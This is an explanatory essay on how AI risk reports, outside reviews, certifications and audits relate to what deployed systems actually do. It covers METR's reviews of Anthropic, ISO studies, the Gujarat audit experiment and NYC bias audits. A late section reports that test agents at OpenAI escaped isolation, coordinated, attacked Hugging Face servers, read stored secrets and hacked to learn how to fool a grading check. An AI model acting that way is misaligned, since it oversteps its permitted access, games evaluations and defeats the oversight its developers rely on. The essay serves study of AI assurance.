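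Anthropic went through eight ways sabotage might happen, including hidden weaknesses in code, corrupted training data for later models, and interference with government decisions. The list makes it easier to see what Anthropic might have missed. A similar list would have been useful in DeepMind's case, where the reviewers had to draw up their own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight numbered claims. The first, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' aims and the company's safeguards. One claim, "threat modeling is sufficient", is the kind of side-claim about completeness that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is hardly independent.

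The blog commentary on the August report noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also took a less favourable view of the known chemical and biological weapons risk after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The February rating therefore depended partly on a safeguard that wasn't working as Anthropic believed. Readers of the February report could not have found the gap, even by checking its argument carefully.

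The disclosure counts in favour of regular reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his newsletter, says he was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it didn't have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

Anthropic's standard for continuing its work differs from that of a traditional safety case. In February, it judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", counting as a benefit its ability to remain a leading AI company and use that position to do good. It also distinguished two risks, the one its models add to those from other developers and the one the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The first can look small simply because competitors are dangerous. Publishing an assessment of both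 makes this harder to hide, but Anthropic still decides how much weight to give its own continued success.

### METR's reviews and the factor of two

An outside reviewer's access limits how good its review can be, and METR's access has varied considerably. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic had sent it.

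In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also argues that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

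The misalignment section of the August report received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but needing a company's permission to publish puts an evaluator in a weak position if the two seriously disagree.

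METR had much more direct access to the evidence on automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training runs and time with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR also read a private version of the August report, which differed from the public one on an important point.

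Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

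METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR concludes that the August report understated the acceleration, and thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic set the threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the policy in force since July 2026, the threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than, for example, more computing power. The vendor of the ranking tool was in a similar position, because the uncertainty in its ratio of 0.80 was far larger than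 the ratio's distance from the limit.

This finding is also highly uncertain. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Little of this uncertainty reached the public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

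METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since methods for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could add to the risk. METR was able to say where redactions affected its conclusions, which is better than leaving evidence out without saying so, but outsiders still can't properly check its judgement and have to trust it.

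Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Writing in a personal capacity, she read the published version as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it might cross it imminently.

The episode is the best evidence so far that outside review of these reports has some value. METR found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately, on a question that Anthropic's own policy treats as a warning sign. But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access, and its review appeared almost four months after the mid-July date its conclusion applies to.

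### What the EU code and company policies require

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accept more regular duties, and can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Before putting such a model on the market, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security model report. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

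The developer also has to state under what conditions that justification would no longer hold and how it decided to go ahead. Both were among the things Barrett and colleagues could not find in DeepMind's case. The public may not benefit much, because the report goes to the AI Office and the developer has to publish a summary only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The code also covers how developers organise risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about that management. It must describe these arrangements in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. In the Nimrod project, a named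 risk owner with the means to act might have asked why hazard H73 was still open.

Google DeepMind's framework provides for a safety case once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic's policy now centres on periodic risk reports. Greenblatt compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found no clear commitment to a high-assurance safety case in any of them, and no mechanism that would enforce one. The companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons between its February and August reports.

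California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by penalizing large developers that break their published frameworks, but it doesn't stop a developer from promising less in the next version.

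## Whether certification and disclosure change what organisations do

It is hard to tell whether obtaining a certificate changes how a vendor works, or whether publishing a safety framework changes how a developer works, because participation is usually voluntary and better-run organisations may be more likely to take part.

Suppose certification has no effect on how companies that sell hiring tools behave. Of 100 vendors, 50 are careful and 50 are careless, and 10% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones sell a seriously biased tool. If 40 careful vendors and 10 careless ones obtain certificates, 8 of the 50 certified vendors will be selling a biased tool, compared with 17 of the 50 others. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that certified vendors were about half as likely to sell a biased tool, even though certification had changed nothing. An employer could still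 use the certificate to choose a better vendor, but a government that required every vendor to get one would not reduce the number of biased tools.

### Evidence from ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

Researchers try to deal with this problem by comparing certified firms with uncertified ones that looked similar beforehand. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, did this for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each firm's probability of adopting the standard from its recorded characteristics, then matched adopters with non-adopters that had similar probabilities. Their online appendix reports that only about 0.6% of the firms in the data adopted ISO 9001 in a typical year, so they had many non-adopters to choose from.

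According to the working paper version of *Quality Management and Job Quality*, companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard were far less likely to go out of business than those that didn't. Adopters that survived also grew faster in sales, employment and payroll.

Matching can only remove recorded differences between firms. A company that plans to expand may get a certificate because a new customer insists on one, and a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to spend money on an audit. Either could produce some of the difference between certified and uncertified firms, even if certification doesn't improve how a firm works. Higher sales are also weak evidence of better products, because customers who require ISO 9001 will buy from certified suppliers whether or not the standard has improved the suppliers' products.

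ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. Pollution, like a biased ranking, mostly harms people outside the company, so the company has less reason of its own to reduce it. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash had thought might allow members to shirk.

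Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* also found, among about 3,700 facilities, that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation. A plant could reduce its pollution without joining, but fewer people would know. The shared reputation gives plants a reason to join, but a weaker reason to do the work the standard requires once they have the certificate.

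Other researchers are less optimistic. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists studies on both sides, including sceptical work by King, Lenox and others. A later systematic review of research on ISO 14001 found that studies tended to share the same aims and methods and to concentrate on a few countries and on positive effects, which made their results rather predictable and optimistic. Many of the favourable studies could share the same fault, so their large number is less reassuring than it looks.

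Certified firms also vary around this average. Aravind and Christmann compared firms by how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, firms that had spent little time or money maintaining their environmental management systems did not perform significantly better or worse than firms that had never adopted the standard. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for adopting a formal policy or certificate without changing daily practice.

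Aravind and Christmann's finding makes it more plausible that the work behind a certificate matters, but it doesn't prove it, because firms that implement a standard thoroughly might have reduced their pollution anyway. Buyers also can't use the certificate to distinguish thorough implementers from superficial ones, since both hold the same one. Two vendors of hiring software could both meet ISO/IEC 42001 on the day of the audit, and one could then leave its impact assessments untouched until just before the next audit.

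### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Dubious companies can be more likely than careful ones to seek certificates, the opposite of the assumption in the hiring example. This can happen when certificates are easy to get, because dubious companies have more to gain from looking respectable. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found this pattern among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

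Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with the findings of SiteAdvisor, a service that rated the safety of websites, and found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, which suggests it did not arise just because large commercial sites both need seals and have more ways to harm users than a simple page of text. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

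He also argued that issuers had little reason to write tough rules or enforce them, because they received a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that passed had first had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself. Both sides could be partly right. TRUSTe may have attracted worse sites than average and improved each a little, but not enough to bring them up to the average. They were also measuring different things, since TRUSTe's standards concerned consent to the use of personal data, and a site can ask for consent properly and still be untrustworthy in other ways. But a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe would, on average, have been misled.

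### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make audits work comes from a study of industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen group of plants, so better-run plants could not select themselves into the new system.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

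The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid around 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

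- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

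Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that were still under the old rules. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

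The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of boiler readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

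About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

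The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest reports put them at risk of punishment but posed little risk to plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above it.

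Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately. An auditor who faced repeat readings but still needed the plant's business would have had reason to stay lenient.

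The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. Gujarat later adopted part of the reform. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and included them in a revised scheme dated January 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the scheme requires auditors to be assigned at random.

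The reform would be harder to copy for ISO/IEC 42001, because two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a vendor's impact assessment is adequate. A pollution reading has a correct value, and a second person can measure it again ten days later. A bias audit is more like a pollution reading, because another auditor with the same application records can recalculate the selection rates.

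### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use such a tool only if it has been audited within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not limit how large the differences may be.

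The duty applies to the employer, not the vendor, and depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. The ranking tool would be covered if the employer relied on its ranking alone, gave the ranking more weight than any other single criterion, or used it to overrule other conclusions, including those of recruiters. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

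For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a determined job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was outside the law, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample was also largely made up of employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students never applied for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

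Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This was a real change of behaviour, but the company avoided the audit and may have kept using the same tool for applicants in other cities.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios comparing one group's rate with another's fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But people who work in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that, in their experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

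An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The law doesn't penalise the result itself, but the published figures could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the city's fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

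The favourable ratios may therefore reflect which employers publish more than they reflect the tools. The city's rules also let auditors omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted about 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The rule avoids erratic ratios from small samples, but small groups then get no information from the audits.

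Applicants can do little with the reports they find. Most are a page of tables with hardly any explanation, and the law itself doesn't require employers to offer another way to apply, although another law might. An applicant who distrusts the tool may have to look for a different job.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

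A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right place. A low number of complaints is to be expected when a law relies on applicants to report tools they can't see.

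The city department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), still listed the enforcement gaps among the main developments for employers to watch. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

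This evidence doesn't show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The law has created a market for auditors and made a few reports public. But researchers don't know which employers use these tools, so they can't compare hiring before and after the law, or between employers that comply and those that don't.

### Model cards and a code of ethics

Developers also disclose information about AI models without any law requiring it. One way they do this is through model cards, which describe what a model is for, how the developer trained it and what its limits are. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from 6,392 accounts on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The cards varied greatly in how informative they were, and many gave a lot of space to data.

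Detailed model cards were moderately associated with more downloads. If good documentation attracts users, developers have a commercial reason to write it, which may be a more dependable motive than conscience. But downloads don't show that anyone read the card, or that having to write one changed how the developer built the model, since developers can write a card quickly after making all the important decisions.

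A code of ethics is supposed to work earlier, while people are still deciding. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer, then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on real cases. About half were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and shown a short version of it. The rest were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

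The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One decision, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, was whether to write software that would cheat a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write it, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from a fall of 13 percentage points in willingness to cheat to a rise of 24. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer statement rather than with no statement. People answering a questionnaire don't risk their jobs, so a company that disciplined staff for breaking its code might get different results from one that only asked them to read it.

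Students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards were less willing to write the cheating software, and none of the 19 said they would. The researchers suggest that a memorable example may influence developers more than a list of principles. However, students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

### No outcome studies yet for AI standards

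As of 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification or use of the NIST framework makes AI systems safer, fairer or more accurate. The available material is mostly announcements, guides and companies' accounts of their own experience.

Such a study would be difficult at present because researchers can't easily find out who holds a certificate or uses the framework. They would also need outcome data. Potoski and Prakash had emissions data for thousands of facilities, but there is no similar record of errors or bias in commercial AI.

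For hiring tools, researchers could run the test with paired CVs on many vendors' products every few months. A funder could then take a group of vendors that wanted certification and offer to pay for a randomly chosen half, while the other half waited a year. If the certified vendors' tools improved more over that year, researchers could attribute much of the difference to certification. The study would need the vendors' cooperation, and those that agreed would probably be among the more careful.

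### Who pays, who sees the results and who checks again

The older studies suggest when an audit is likely to affect behaviour, but they cover different problems, and only Gujarat's arrangements were tested in a randomised experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who sees the result | Further checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | The company | Anyone can learn of the certificate, but not usually the findings | Later audits by a body the company pays | Mixed, with little sign of benefit where firms put in little effort |
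| New York bias audits | The employer | The public, if the employer posts the report | Few, and the city's reviews missed problems | Few reports, nearly all favourable |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant and the regulator | Rare | Many false reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment and a central fund | The plant and the regulator | Repeat readings for 20% | Far fewer false reports and less pollution at the dirtiest plants |

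Audits can be useful even when the client pays the auditor. Potoski and Prakash found lower emissions under ISO 14001, where companies pay their own auditors. But the plants in that study were also subject to the Clean Air Act, so outsiders other than the auditor had an interest in their emissions. Paying for a favourable report was easier and more tempting where the report was almost the only evidence, as in Gujarat before the reform.

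Publication had less effect than its supporters might expect. New York relied heavily on it, but employers with bad results could avoid publishing them. The Gujarat reports went only to the plant and the regulator, yet the worst polluters responded once the reports were accurate, because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Disclosure seems to change what a company does only if someone with power over the company reads it or the company benefits from disclosing, as it would from detailed model cards if they do attract users.

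Second checks are the condition that AI certification could copy most easily. Accreditation bodies already watch certification bodies at work, but an auditor who knows that someone is watching has a strong reason to be thorough that day. In Gujarat, auditors knew that one in five of their readings would be repeated, but not which ones. An accreditation body could choose a fifth of a certifier's ISO/IEC 42001 audits after they were finished and send a second auditor to re-examine the same records. The second auditor might disagree with the first on matters of judgement, but could tell if the first had never asked for the impact assessment.

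New York City could adopt most of the Gujarat package for its bias audits. It could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on employers that use these tools, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the ratios. It could also require employers to file every report with the city, including the bad ones. Employers would object to the cost and the risk of lawsuits, and auditors would still need data that often only the vendor holds.

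Even this would not affect an employer that says the law doesn't apply to it. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. These plants usually claimed that they weren't eligible, much as 23 of the 26 employers did when the researchers wrote to them about New York's law.

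## Why documents and deployed AI systems come apart

A hiring tool's certificate, test report and assurance case can all be honest and still not describe the system an employer is running. The auditors may have examined a different part of the vendor's business, or the tool may have changed since the audit. The employer may use it for a purpose the vendor never considered, or the test may have relied on a condition that doesn't hold in practice.

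### When the auditors examined something else

Suppose the vendor adds an AI agent that writes to the top-ranked applicants and books interviews. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the ranking tool. The company that made the agent's language model has published a safety report, but it covers only the model. Neither document gives the employer evidence about whether the agent invites the right people.

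Buyers of many well-known agents are in a similar position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found some compliance standard, such as a data security audit or ISO/IEC 42001, for all but five. But the developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself.

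A report on the model is a poor substitute for one on the deployed system, because much of the risk comes from what the developer connects to the model. A language model can only draft a mistaken rejection letter, but an agent with access to the employer's email can send it to 400 people. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model risk "false assurance".

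Researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 AI agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found all eight for Claude Code, but only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. A blank entry doesn't show that the developer did no testing, because the researchers used only public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the agents.

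### When the tool changes after the assessment

The ranking tool can change without a new version number. If it follows written instructions, someone at the vendor might add "prefer candidates with recent experience", and within a day the tool would be marking down career breaks. The vendor's spring test with 300 pairs of CVs would still accurately record how the tool behaved then, but it would not cover this change.

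The change may also come from a supplier. Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the agents' developers don't make those models. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for office work, selects an OpenAI model automatically. Nine other products let customers choose between models from different companies, so two customers of the same product may be running different systems. A hiring vendor that offered three models for five kinds of vacancy would have to test fifteen combinations, and repeat some of the tests whenever a supplier updated its model.

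When many products rely on a few suppliers, some of this work is easier because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But a fault in one update can also affect many products at once.

### When the customer uses it differently

The employer might start using the warehouse tool to rank managers, or decide that having a recruiter approve each of the agent's messages takes too long and drop that step. The vendor's documents would still accurately describe the product it sold, but not how the employer now uses it.

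HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for their actions by default, but a customer can set one to start whenever a record changes and work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot has security certifications for its share of the work. It also hired a firm to try to break into the product, but the researchers found no published methods or results.

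The documentation for seven of the 13 business products in the Index describes safeguards that customers can set up, but doesn't describe any way to contain an agent that misbehaves.

### The agents that OpenAI thought were isolated

A hiring vendor may test its screening system on one CV at a time, assuming that applicants act independently. But applicants can tell one another online which phrases raise a score, and the test won't show what happens when they do.

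A similar assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, with far more serious results. The company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but agents cooperated, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concentrated on the week of the attack.

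| What the tests assumed | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Agents can't reach the internet | An agent reached it on 26 May, and others did so again in July after OpenAI had rebuilt the system involved |
| Staff would notice a breakout | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about a week after it peaked |
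| A pass means the agent solved the exercise as intended | OpenAI's automatic marking checked the answer but not how the agent got it |

Some people at OpenAI had known since late May that the isolation was failing, because an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the security team rebuilt the affected system in early July, the people in charge did not know how significant the messages were. The tests that led to the attack began about six weeks after one of their main assumptions had failed. As with hazard H73 on the Nimrod, the organisation had the information but didn't act on it.

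The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

A safety report on OpenAI's public products would have revealed little about this danger, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do, and had given some agents far more capacity for reasoning than customers get. Reducing safeguards is a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but safety then depends heavily on the model's isolation.

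The published description of ExploitGym says that it checks whether a solution uses the intended weakness, but OpenAI also left this check out of its own version. Agents that had read about the check already had the answers by cheating, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the check. A human reader who knew the published rules could also wrongly take a pass in OpenAI's tests as proof that the solution used the intended weakness.

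According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's incident may have been unusually large, but OpenAI was not the only developer to overestimate how well its tests were isolated.

### How many government algorithms have a record

Some systems have no document at all, as with the missing safety cases in the NHS. If one of the employer's regional offices bought the ranking tool independently, head office could publish a list of its AI systems that looks complete but omits the tool.

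The UK government tries to prevent this in the public sector with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments, and other public bodies that deal directly with the public, must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with people. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs* (2026), the public register held 33 records when a parliamentary committee criticised it in March 2025, and 125 a year later. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 bodies.

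Nobody can say what share of the tools in use this represents. A minister said in a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that the government has no single mandatory system for counting them. The month before, the head of the responsible department had told MPs he was "pretty confident" that the register covered most of them, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. He may be right, but outsiders can't check without a total.

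The government did meet one target. By the end of 2025, it had published records for all the relevant tools it had identified in departments as of March that year, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The target excluded public bodies attached to departments, tools that had not been identified by March, and tools introduced later. It could therefore be met even if departments had failed to identify some of their own tools.

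Enforcement is mainly through funding, since a team that asks for funding for a tool must first commit to publishing a record. This should work for large new projects, but it could miss an AI feature added for free in an update to software the department already has.

Departments may also withhold details that would help fraudsters, and they decide for themselves which details those are. By February 2026, only 11 records mentioned fraud, and the public can't tell whether this is because departments are hiding tools, neglecting to record them or not using many.

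Australia has had a similar dispute over which government bodies need an AI transparency statement. Region (2026) reported that researchers there found 30 bodies that seemed to need one but had none. The agency in charge of the policy considers some of them out of scope.

### The allegations against Delve

A vendor might also show the employer a security report describing tests that nobody ran. Checking the report's scope and version won't reveal this, because whoever fabricated it can get both right.

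In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, an American startup that helps companies prepare for security audits, of supplying false reports. The group published its allegations in *Delve*, along with what it said were leaked documents. The allegations concern ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which auditors assess how a company protects its customers' data. DeepDelver alleged that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions for audit firms that "rubber stamp reports", as quoted by The American Bazaar. Development Corporate, a business website, says the investigation found identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

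Delve denied that it generates the reports. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Lovable, an AI company that the accusers had linked to Delve, said it was not a Delve customer, which is a reason for some caution about the accusers' other claims.

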